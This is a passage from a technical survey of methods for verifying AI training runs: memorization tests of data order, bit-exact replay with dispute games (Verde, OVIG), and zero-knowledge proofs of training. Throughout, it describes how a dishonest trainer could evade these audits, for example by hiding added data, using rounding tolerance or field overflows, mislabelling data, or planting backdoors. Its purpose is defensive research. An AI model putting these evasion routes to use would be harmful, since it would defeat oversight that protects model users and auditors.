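Suppose the average validation loss is 3.2 at both checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.3 to 3.0. Memorization of that passage rises from −0.1 to 0.2, so Δ is 0.3. A large Δ suggests that the trainer used the passage in that segment.

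To test the order, the verifier estimates z, the median Δ across the whole training set. It then samples n examples from the segment the trainer claims to have used and counts the number t for which Δ exceeds z. If the claimed segment had no special connection with the checkpoint, each example would exceed the median with probability one half. The p-value is therefore

Pr[X ≥ t], where X ~ Binomial(n, ½).

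For instance, if 65 of 100 examples exceed the median, the p-value is about 0.002. The verifier can pool results from all the checkpoints, so it needs few examples from each. The test shows only which segment an example belongs to, not its exact position. The trainer must also save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

A related test estimates how much of a segment the trainer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like the validation set. The verifier finds the value of Δ that a tenth of the validation examples fall below, then measures the share of the segment's examples below that value. Dividing this share by one tenth gives λ, an approximate upper bound on the fraction skipped. If the trainer skipped half the segment at random, at least 5 per cent of its examples should fall below the value, giving λ ≥ 0.5. A high λ does not prove that the trainer skipped anything, but the verifier can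 use it to choose which segments to replay.

These tests require only the loss on a few examples, which takes about a third of the computation of training on them. If 1 per cent of each segment is sampled, the tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run, not counting any replays.

### Experiments on language models

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments. They also used published checkpoints of three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developer, EleutherAI, released the exact order of the training data.

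On average, memorization of each segment peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The pattern vanished when the researchers compared the GPT-2 checkpoints with a different random order. It was clearer in larger models and weaker late in training, when the learning rate is low. In the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, recent examples were hard to tell apart from unseen ones, but they remained clearly distinguishable in the largest Pythia model.

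The table shows how the tests responded to false records of GPT-2 training.

| What the trainer did | Memorization tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a different run after checkpoint 9 | Memory of earlier segments breaks off | Weights jump |
| Invented checkpoints by interpolating from the fifth to the last | Usual peaks are missing | Validation loss can look normal |
| Skipped 5, 50 or 95% of the data | λ is higher than for an honest run | Replay can confirm it |
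| Added 50% more web text to one segment | No difference | Weights move further; replay does not match |
| Added 5% more data, from GitHub, to one segment | No difference | Weights move further; replay does not match |

The estimate of skipped data was poor for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but good for the larger ones. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, λ was about 0.05 for an honest run of the largest model, so a verifier could not rule out that the trainer had skipped a few per cent of the examples.

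Later work found traces of training order in much larger models. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They correlated the probability each model gave to training examples with the order in which the base model had seen them. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted to show that one model derives from another, and did not test whether a developer had declared all its data. Their result suggests that the effect Choi and colleagues rely on is not limited to small models.

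### Data that the trainer does not declare

Memorization tests cannot reveal added data because the verifier has no undeclared examples to test. The declared examples still show the expected peaks, whatever else the trainer used. The seed does not reveal added data either, since a trainer can follow the certified order and insert extra examples between or within the batches.

The full protocol therefore falls back on having the verifier replay some segments. As in Proof-of-Learning, the verifier picks those in which the weights moved unusually far, plus some at random. The random ones matter because a trainer that added data to every segment would raise all the distances, leaving no outlier. A trainer might also keep the distance normal by removing as much declared data as it adds, but the test for skipped data could then expose it.

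Replay was more sensitive than the distance the weights moved in a further experiment with the smallest Pythia model. Choi and colleagues added 1/32 more data to a single segment near the start, middle or end of training. Replay distinguished the altered segments from unaltered ones, but the distance the weights moved was visibly different only in the middle of the run.

A modest addition to a few segments can therefore go unnoticed if it does not make them stand out. If the trainer altered one of GPT-2's 18 segments and the verifier replayed two at random, the verifier would have only an 11 per cent chance of picking the altered one. Each segment in the main experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5 per cent addition came to roughly 25 million. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours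 that a particular input triggers. They also warn that a trainer might secretly lower the learning rate to disguise a large change in the weights.

The seed rule also requires the trainer to have its data before training starts. A developer that receives data in large batches can derive a new seed for each batch. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data as it trains, so the rule does not apply. This is a serious gap because developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning.

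In 2026, Liu and Sharma compared the method of Choi and colleagues with their own system, which records every update and rechecks 1 per cent of them. They substituted, added and removed training sequences, spreading the changes evenly over the run. They found that Choi and colleagues' method was reasonably fast but could not reliably detect additions. Their own system detected all three kinds of change with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. However, Liu and Sharma describe what they tested as a statistical check, and Choi and colleagues had proposed replaying random segments instead to detect evenly spread additions. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against relying on memorization alone, but weaker evidence against the full protocol, which includes replays.

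## Settling disputes by exact replay: optimistic verification and Verde

The replays that Jia, Choi and their colleagues designed tolerate small differences, because honest machines round differently, and a dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance. If honest machines always produced the same bits, the verifier could compare hashes, and two parties who disagreed about a run could find the first step where their results differed. Several research groups have therefore tried to make training bit-exact across machines. Most of their schemes are "optimistic", meaning the trainer's result stands unless a challenge or a spot check shows it is wrong.

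### Why two processors disagree

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of nearly every operation. The order of operations then matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding the same three numbers in two orders gives two answers:

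(65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0.

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65503. But at that size the format can represent only every 32nd whole number, so the computer rounds the sum to −65504 and the 1 is lost.

Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a long sum of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among thousands of threads running at once. According to Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the work differently on each. Memory delays also vary, which changes the order in which threads finish. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short vectors on two NVIDIA GPUs and got the correct answer,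 0.0020, on an A100 but 0 on an L40S.

Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that it only makes a computation repeatable on the same machine. Getting the same bits on different hardware is harder, because machines differ in more than the order in which they add numbers. Some machines round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Each platform also has its own random number generator, so the same seed gives a different sequence on each.

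Inputs that differ by a single bit have very different hashes. In the standard text encoding, the characters 0 and 1 differ in one bit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 5feceb66 and 6b86b273. A verifier can therefore tell from unequal hashes that two checkpoints differ, but not whether the cause is a rounding error or a planted backdoor. Each training step also starts from the result of the last, so one stray bit early in a run will normally change every later hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that optimistic protocols rely on two correct executions giving identical output.

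### Recording which way the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues consider a client who pays a trainer for a model and later suspects something is wrong with it. The client can ask a verifier to repeat the run. If the verifier gets a different model, it has to convince a judge, who can repeat only a small part of the training. This works only if an honest verifier gets exactly the same result as an honest trainer, even on a different type of GPU.

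Rounding errors first appear in the last digits of a number, so their method has both parties compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This usually removes the digits on which the parties disagree, but it fails when their results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that they round to whole numbers. If the trainer computes 2.4999 and the verifier 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the verifier to 3, which turns a difference of 0.0002 into a difference of 1.

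The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded. In this example it records "down", and the verifier follows the log and also rounds to 2. But logging a direction for every number would cause errors. If the trainer computes 2.0001 and the verifier 1.9999, both round to 2, but an entry of "down" would make the verifier round to 1. So the trainer records a direction only if its result is further than a threshold τ from the rounded value, and otherwise writes "ignore". If the threshold is too low, the verifier makes false corrections, and if it is too high, the verifier misses real disagreements. Srivastava and colleagues set the threshold separately for each type of operation, using examples that two GPUs had rounded differently. They used 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers for convolutions, which are common in image models, and 0.499 for normalization layers, on which GPUs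 seem to disagree less.

They tested the method on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. In each case, the verifier reproduced the trainer's weights exactly. When the parties rounded without using the log, their models diverged.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Full training on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, 1 epoch |
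| Ordinary training, per step | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer, per step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier, per step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log, per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the verifier, per step | About 25 | About 21 |

The main drawback is the size of the log. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so at 96 megabytes each the complete log would fill about 7.5 terabytes. Before compression, a ResNet-50 step produces roughly 456 million entries, of which only about 25 lead to a correction, but the trainer cannot reliably predict which ones the verifier will need. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits, removed the need for corrections in both tasks but slowed training.

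The log also gives the trainer some influence over the verifier's result. A trainer that knows which GPU the verifier will use can find the n values that the two machines would round differently and choose the model it prefers from up to 2ⁿ possibilities. All of these models come from the declared data and settings, so the trainer can't insert a backdoor of its choice this way. The models are also very similar. Srivastava and colleagues found an average distance of 1.1 between the weights of models trained on different GPUs, compared with 133 between models trained on the same data in different orders. They left a full study of what a trainer could gain in this way to future work.

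Badash and colleagues later found a way to reproduce a GPU's arithmetic without extra work by the trainer. They ran specially chosen matrices through NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication circuits to learn the order in which the circuits add and how they round, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. In tests covering three generations of GPU, the program reproduced 4,096 by 4,096 matrix multiplications bit for bit. The verifier only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. However, the program covers only matrix multiplication, and every other operation in a training step must also match before the verifier can compare hashes. Ordinary processors are also much slower at this work, so the method is better suited to checking selected steps than to repeating a whole run.

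### Searching for the first difference

Once honest runs match exactly, the parties can settle a dispute by searching for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Srivastava and colleagues adapted this search from a "verification game" designed for blockchains. The trainer hashes its checkpoints during the run, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and gives the verifier the root. The verifier repeats the run using the rounding log and builds its own tree. The verifier confirms the model if the roots match; otherwise, the parties compare hashes down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs.

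In the toy run where the trainer cheated at step 2, its weights are 12, 12, 9 and 6 instead of 12, 8, 7 and 5. The parties' roots differ, so they compare their hashes for the first two checkpoints together, which also differ, and then for the first checkpoint alone, which match. The first disagreement is therefore at step 2. The judge replays only that step, gets 8 instead of 12, and rules against the trainer. Each comparison halves the number of checkpoints left to search, so a million checkpoints would take only about twenty comparisons.

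To reject a model, the verifier must use the search to identify an interval that the judge can replay; an accusation of cheating is not enough. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash within the time allowed fails the audit. The heaviest computation comes before the search, when the verifier must repeat the entire run to find out whether there is anything to dispute.

### Verde: rival trainers and a weak referee

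In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the client gives the same job to two or more trainers from the start. If the trainers return the same model, the client accepts it. If not, a referee decides between them. The client can act as referee even if it has far too little computing power to train the model. This approach, called refereed delegation, came from earlier work on ordinary computer programs. The client gets the right model as long as at least one trainer is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be.

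Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible versions of the basic mathematical operations in a training step, so that honest trainers would get the same results. For each entry in a matrix product, RepOps adds the terms one after another in a fixed order. The entries do not depend on one another, so the GPU can still compute many at once. With RepOps, trainers need no rounding log. Arun and colleagues criticise the log because nothing guarantees that GPU errors will stay within the extra digits, and because computing in higher precision gives up the savings of low-precision training. Their own implementation, though, supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

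In the first phase of a dispute, the referee looks for the training step at which the trainers parted. Hashing the state after every step would be slow, since it takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor for Llama-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The trainers therefore save N widely spaced checkpoints during the run and send the referee the hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs. Both trainers then go back to the last checkpoint on which they agreed and repeat only the disputed interval, this time saving N more closely spaced checkpoints. They continue until the checkpoints are one step apart. The fraction of training that each of them repeats is at most

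1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

Suppose a run has 1,000,000 steps, N is 100, and the trainers first disagree at step 437,612.

| Round | Steps between checkpoints | Last match | First difference | Steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 430,000 | 440,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 437,600 | 437,700 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 437,611 | 437,612 | 100 |

The search takes three rounds. The first requires no repetition because its checkpoints come from the original run, so each trainer repeats only 10,100 steps, or 1.01 per cent of the training. Each trainer sends the referee about 300 hashes, totalling less than 10 kilobytes. With 20 checkpoints per level, the trainers would repeat a little over 5 per cent but store a fifth as much. For Llama-8B, the weights in 100 checkpoints fill 3.2 terabytes, and the optimizer's running averages can triple that.

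The referee could now replay the disputed step, but for a large model even one step needs a lot of memory. The second phase therefore narrows the dispute to a single operation. The trainers list every operation in the step in an agreed order, including those that compute the gradients and update the optimizer. For each operation, they hash its description together with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hashes in the first phase are Merkle roots of these lists, so neither trainer can change its list between the phases. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists disagree and then settles the dispute as follows.

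| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | Compares them with the model the client specified |
| An input | Checks its hash against the agreed checkpoint or the earlier operation that produced it |
| An output | Recomputes the operation |

Only a disputed output requires significant computation, which Arun and colleagues put at about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the operation is still too large, the referee can divide it into smaller pieces and search again.

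The trainers bear most of the overhead, because RepOps is slower than ordinary software. The table gives the extra time Arun and colleagues measured.

| Model | Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
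| Llama, 8 billion weights | Fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Fixed-order addition leaves much of the GPU idle when the matrices are small, which partly explains why the smallest model did so badly on the A100. The client also has to pay for at least two runs. Even with an overhead of 67 per cent per run, two trainers cost 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run.

If every trainer is dishonest, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts that trainer's false model. If they all submit the same false model, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of trainers that are unlikely to collude or share a fault, as they might if they all used the same data centre.

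### From one GPU to a cluster

Large training runs use many GPUs, which add up their gradients over a network, and the order of those additions also affects the result. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company that developed Verde, extended RepOps to fix that order. They then used it for the complete training run of OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The run covered 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps and took about 28 days of computing on 48 H100 GPUs. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs, and each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. A single machine can therefore replay a step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, then compare the result with the hash that Gensyn published for that step.

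Most steps took 28 seconds on the cluster, so one H100 would need roughly 22 minutes for each and more than three and a half years for the whole run. Gensyn proposes that many independent verifiers each check a few steps. This covers the run only if each step is checked by at least one honest verifier. Gensyn released full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so a verifier that picks a step in between may first have to replay the steps since the last checkpoint.

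Ordinary software trained the same model 5.2 times as fast as Gensyn did on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times as fast on eight. The gap would be wider if it included the six seconds per step that Gensyn spent on hashing. Partly because training was slow, Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scored lower on most tests.

Newer methods may add much less overhead. Fixing the order of additions is not enough to make results match across manufacturers, because their chips round low-precision results differently partway through a sum. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding during the sum, since an exact sum is the same in any order. It trains with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a GPU's usual 32-bit accumulator can often hold the sum exactly. The software checks which sums are certain to be held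 exactly and computes the rest by a slower exact method. In a 200-step test, an 8-billion-weight model had the same training state, bit for bit, on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Across three models, the method made each step take 12 to 77 per cent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training. At frontier scale, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is already deterministic from end to end.

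### OVIG: random checks by a committee

Some designs keep the optimistic approach but accept small numerical differences. *TAO* (2025) describes a search for a single disputed operation, using error limits instead of exact matches. OVIG, by Su and colleagues, compares gradients within a calibrated tolerance and uses random checks rather than waiting for a complaint. The model's owner publishes the starting model, data and training rules, a trainer performs the run, and a committee replays a random sample of it.

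The trainer divides the run into intervals of s steps and commits to the training state at each boundary in a single ordered list, so each interval starts where the previous one ended. The trainable weights in the first state must match the published starting model, and those in the last state must match the model that the trainer returns. Without the second requirement, a trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a different model. Any frozen weights must also be unchanged.

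After the trainer posts its commitments, the protocol hashes them together with a new public random value, such as the hash of a later blockchain block, to produce the audit seed. This seed determines which intervals to check. Because the trainer does not know the random value when it posts them, it cannot prepare several versions of its commitments and choose the one whose sample misses the false intervals. Every committee member replays the chosen intervals, and the committee decides by majority vote.

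Su and colleagues estimated the computation and storage needed to verify a million-step run in which a trainer fine-tunes 25 million of the weights in Qwen3-4B, a language model. The run divides into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and a 5 per cent sample contains 25 of them. With a committee of five, total computation would be 14.3 per cent higher than for unverified training, and storage would be 46 gibibytes. By the same accounting, verification with rounding logs would add 4.75 times as much computation and need about 1,149 times as much storage, because the log has to cover the whole model even when the trainer changes only a small part of it.

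In one test, the trainer tried to change Qwen3-4B's predictions on 100 chosen examples. It changed 86 when unconstrained, but none when it had to stay within OVIG's tolerance. Ordinary performance tests would probably have missed such tampering. In a separate experiment, the same kind of attack changed all ten targeted predictions of an image classifier but lowered its overall accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

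These results apply to intervals that the committee actually opens. If only one of the 500 is false, a sample of 25 has a 5 per cent chance of including it. Su and colleagues therefore also require a deposit, which the trainer loses if any interval fails. Let p be the probability of detection, η the probability that an honest run fails, R the trainer's fee and L the deposit. If cheating saves the trainer an amount C in computing costs and is worth V to it in other ways, honesty pays better when

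(p − η)(R + L) > C + (1 − p)V.

With p at 5 per cent and η at 0.5 per cent, the fee and deposit together must exceed 21 times V, even if cheating saves no computation. That might deter a contractor that wants to cut corners, but it offers little protection against a trainer that values a hidden backdoor more than any deposit the owner could demand.

OVIG also needs a majority of the committee to be honest, while Verde needs only one honest trainer. The tolerance has to suit the training job. When Su and colleagues calibrated it on one dataset and used it on another, it rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals.

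### When a challenge can succeed

All these schemes depend on at least one honest party with enough computing power to replay the training. Spot checks require replaying only a few intervals, but a verifier using rounding logs must repeat the entire run, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times the computing time of ordinary training. In Verde, the honest party is one of the trainers and does a full training run. Very few organisations could do this for a frontier model. If several verifiers share the work, each needs less computing power, but one honest verifier among them is no longer enough, because a dishonest one can approve a false step that nobody else checks.

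The honest party also needs the training data, the settings, the random seeds and the weights. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that, for a proprietary model, their scheme works only if the trainer is willing to share the weights with the verifier. OVIG does not keep the data private during an audit either. Companies may accept this when they outsource a job to a contractor, but rival laboratories or governments are much less likely to. The isolated cluster that Shavit proposed, which both sides would trust, could protect the data during a replay, but it would have to be large enough for the job.

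Finally, somebody has to raise the dispute in time. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes optimistic systems in which a result becomes final only after a challenge window of several days. A window that short suits blockchain transactions better than large training runs. A verifier that starts repeating a three-month run after it ends will need about three more months on similar hardware, and the developer may have released the model by then. The window must therefore be much longer, or the verifier must replay the training during the run. The trainer also has to keep its checkpoints, data and logs until the window closes, because without them an honest verifier cannot show where the run went wrong.

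## Kaizen and later zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs make it possible to verify a training step without replaying it. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that it computed the step correctly, and anyone can check the proof in far less time than it took to make. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as a way to certify that a result came from the claimed computation while keeping the data and the model private. Proving a step takes the trainer much more computation than performing it.

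### A training step as a set of equations

Most of these proof systems work in a finite field. In the simplest kind, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and sums and products wrap around at p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. Real systems use much larger primes, often near 2^255.

To prove a step, the trainer first writes it as equations in the field. The toy run moves its weight halfway towards the batch, so each step must satisfy

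2wₜ − wₜ₋₁ − dₜ = 0.

At step 2, the honest values give 2 × 8 − 12 − 4 = 0. The trainer that secretly trained on the number 12 recorded a weight of 12, which gives 2 × 12 − 12 − 4 = 8 instead of 0, so no valid proof exists for that record. A real training step needs many more equations, covering the model's predictions, its error, the gradients and the update.

A finite field has no fractions such as 5.5. In the field with p = 97, half of 11 is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108, which wraps around to 11. Proof systems therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, which multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number. After each multiplication, the trainer has to divide by the scale and round again. Suppose the scale is 10 and the product is 53. The correct quotient is q = 5 with remainder r = 3, and the trainer must prove that 53 = 10q + r. But q = 15 and r = 0 also satisfy this equation,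 because 150 wraps around to 53. The trainer must therefore also prove that q and r lie within the permitted ranges.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dishonest trainer can cause such overflows to make a false model look valid. It introduces range checks to prevent this for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and says the same weakness can affect proof systems for other kinds of model.

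The finished proof concerns commitments. Let C_M be the published commitment to the model M, and C_D the commitment to the dataset D. In the notation of Melissaris and colleagues, with r and ρ as the secret random values in the commitments, the trainer proves that it knows M and D such that

C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ) and M = Train(D).

For one step, the proof refers to the commitments before and after the update, and to the batch. It shows that the update was computed correctly from the committed batch, but it doesn't show what the batch contains. If the toy trainer commits to 12 and trains on 12, it gets a valid proof. Proving that the data meet some rule requires a separate proof.

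### Sumcheck on a small matrix product

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in a neural network, and the usual way to prove it was done correctly is the sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. For example, if matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The trainer wants to convince the verifier that C is correct without the verifier multiplying the matrices.

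The verifier first picks two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. It uses u to mix the rows of C, taking (1 − u) times the first row plus u times the second, which gives (67, 78). It then mixes these two numbers the same way, using v, and gets −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100, or 3 in the field. If any entry of C were wrong, this value would probably be wrong too.

The same mixing turns the rows of A into (5, 6) and the columns of B into (8, 10). The claim about the whole product has become a claim about a single sum:

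5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100 = 3.

The trainer now replaces each pair of numbers with a line through them. The expression 5 + X equals 5 at X = 0 and 6 at X = 1, while 8 + 2X equals 8 and 10. The trainer multiplies the two and sends the verifier the result:

g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 3. It then picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144 = 47. The two lines at X = 4 should have the values 9 and 16, and their product is 47, so the verifier accepts.

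Suppose instead that the trainer claims the last entry of C is 51. The mixed value rises by uv = 6, to 9, so the trainer needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. It might send 43 + 18X + 2X². At X = 4 this gives 50, which does not match 47. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false sum passes this check with probability at most 2/97. With a prime near 2^255, the risk is negligible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts it below 2⁻²⁴⁸ for the longest sumcheck in its system.

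The saving appears with larger matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The sum to be checked has 4,096 terms, and each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so the protocol takes 12 rounds. The trainer sends three numbers per round, or 36 in all.

At the end, the verifier still needs the values that came out as 9 and 16 in the example, but it cannot compute them because it does not have the matrices. The trainer must have committed to the matrices beforehand with a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of the mixed matrix at one random point without revealing the entries. Without that commitment, the trainer could make up two values that multiply to 47. The messages of plain sumcheck also reveal something about the matrices, so zero-knowledge versions add random masks.

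The verifier works backwards through the network. The last check on each layer leaves a claim about that layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs. In Liang and colleagues' system, the verifier confirms that this claim is exactly the one checked next. A proof of training must extend these checks to the gradients and the parameter update.

Some operations are not sums or products. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. For these, the trainer uses a lookup argument, which proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table. If sᵢ encodes the trainer's pairs, tⱼ the table's entries and mⱼ the number of times each entry occurs, the trainer shows that

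Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

for a random β that the verifier picks after the trainer has committed to its pairs. A pair that is missing from the table leaves a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, except with tiny probability. The verifier has to build the table itself, because a trainer that chose the table could choose the function.

### One proof for the whole run

The first practical proofs of training, from 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In the same year, zkDL extended the approach to deep learning. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), zkDL reduced the overhead of proving by exploiting the structure of the computation. But if each training step has its own proof, the number of proofs grows with the length of the run, and the verifier must check them all.

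Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, keeps the evidence short by making the proofs recursive. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can write it as equations and prove that it carried out the check successfully. Let cₜ be the commitment to the weights after step t, and πₜ the proof at that step. Then πₜ certifies that

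- the weights in cₜ follow from those in cₜ₋₁ by one training step on committed data, and
- πₜ₋₁ is a valid proof for the same commitment cₜ₋₁.

The second condition includes an equality that links each step to the one before it. If πₜ₋₁ ended at one set of weights and step t began from another, the commitments would differ and the trainer could not produce πₜ. In the toy run, π₄ certifies the move from 7 to 5 and the validity of π₃, which certifies the move from 8 to 7 and the validity of π₂, and so on back to the start. The verifier only has to check π₄ and confirm that c₀ commits to the trusted starting weight of 16. It can then discard the intermediate proofs. This is the scheme Valiant imagined for a calculation lasting many generations, applied to gradient descent.

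For each step, Kaizen builds a sumcheck-based proof of mini-batch gradient descent, then combines it with the proof of the earlier steps. Combining the proofs is much of the difficulty, because the trainer has to prove the verifier's work as well as its own. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey revised after Kaizen appeared, explains that Kaizen merges the polynomial commitments so that each new proof has to cover less checking. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that their prover is 43 times as fast as a prover for generic recursive proofs, with at least 224 times less memory overhead.

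The trainer has a complete certificate after every step, so it does not have to decide the number of steps in advance. When a model is built on earlier models, Proof-of-Learning checks each ancestor separately. If every developer used the same proof system for training, one short proof could cover them all.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. The table compares the figures in their February 2024 preprint with later ones that Liang and colleagues quote. The last row multiplies the time per step by 100,000.

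| | Preprint | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit and prove, per step | 22 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Verification time | 103 ms | 130 ms |
| Time to prove 100,000 steps | 4.2 years | 3.5 years |

Verification takes only about a tenth of a second, however long the run is. By comparison, 100,000 separate proofs of the same size would fill 136 gigabytes. But 100,000 steps with 16 images each is a modest training run, equal to 32 passes through CIFAR-10, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that the model is a simplified VGG-11, smaller than the original. They measured their own replay method on a comparable task and found it about 220 times as efficient, which would cut the 4.2 years to about a week. The replay method would need 120 gigabytes of rounding logs and a verifier with access to the data.

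Even if proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 10 billion weights would need about 15 days of proving per step, still with just 16 examples in each batch. More machines could prove different steps at the same time, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. Kaizen shows that a verifier can check a whole training run with little computation, but producing the proof still takes too much computation to be practical for large models.

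### Proving a fine-tuning run

Later systems reduce how much must be proved, commonly by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The trainer adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the shared dimension of B and A) is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 weights, while W contains 16.8 million. The proof must still cover the calculation through W, since the gradients depend on it, but it needs gradients and updates only for B and A.

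*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, applies zero-knowledge proofs to the fine-tuning of open language models with up to 13 billion weights. It proves that the predictions, gradients and update in a single step were computed correctly, using sumcheck for matrix products and lookups for the other operations. To certify a whole run, the verifier would also need proof that each step starts from the commitment in which the previous one ended.

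Akgül and colleagues' scheme does cover a training run. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the starting model, a Merkle root of the dataset, and a hash of a manifest that lists the data sources, the optimizer settings and the permitted approximations. Each step's proof shows that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the trainer applied the declared optimizer correctly, including its running averages, and that the update leads from one model hash to the next. The trainer can let the verifier derive the batches from a public seed or keep the choice of examples secret. Keeping it secret adds 6.4 per cent to the proving time.

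The proofs can also enforce quotas. Each example carries a label such as "medical" or "finance", and the trainer proves that the number of examples it used from each category in an epoch stayed within a limit. In the experiments, the limit for medical examples was 600 per epoch. These proofs show more than Kaizen's about what a model learned from, but they don't check that the labels match the contents. If the trainer labels a medical record as general text before committing to the dataset, the record won't count towards the medical quota.

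The trainer joins the proofs in pairs and repeats this with the results until one proof remains. Joining the proofs of 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs.

| What the proof covers | Size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 220 KB | 7.6 ms |
| 10,000 steps | 2.6 MB | 132 ms |
| The whole run | 4.1 MB | 181 ms |

At rank 8 and 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 16.8 seconds, so proving 100,000 steps would take about 19 days, not counting the time to join the proofs. That would be a major advance on Kaizen, but the figure is hard to assess because Akgül and colleagues do not name the language model or give its size. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove most of the operations in a forward pass (computing a model's predictions, without gradients or an update) for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and only 512 tokens. These results are hard to reconcile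 unless the model in the fine-tuning tests was much smaller.

The description of the chain also has a gap. Akgül and colleagues first define the model hash hₜ as the hash of the weights at step t. They then define it by the rule

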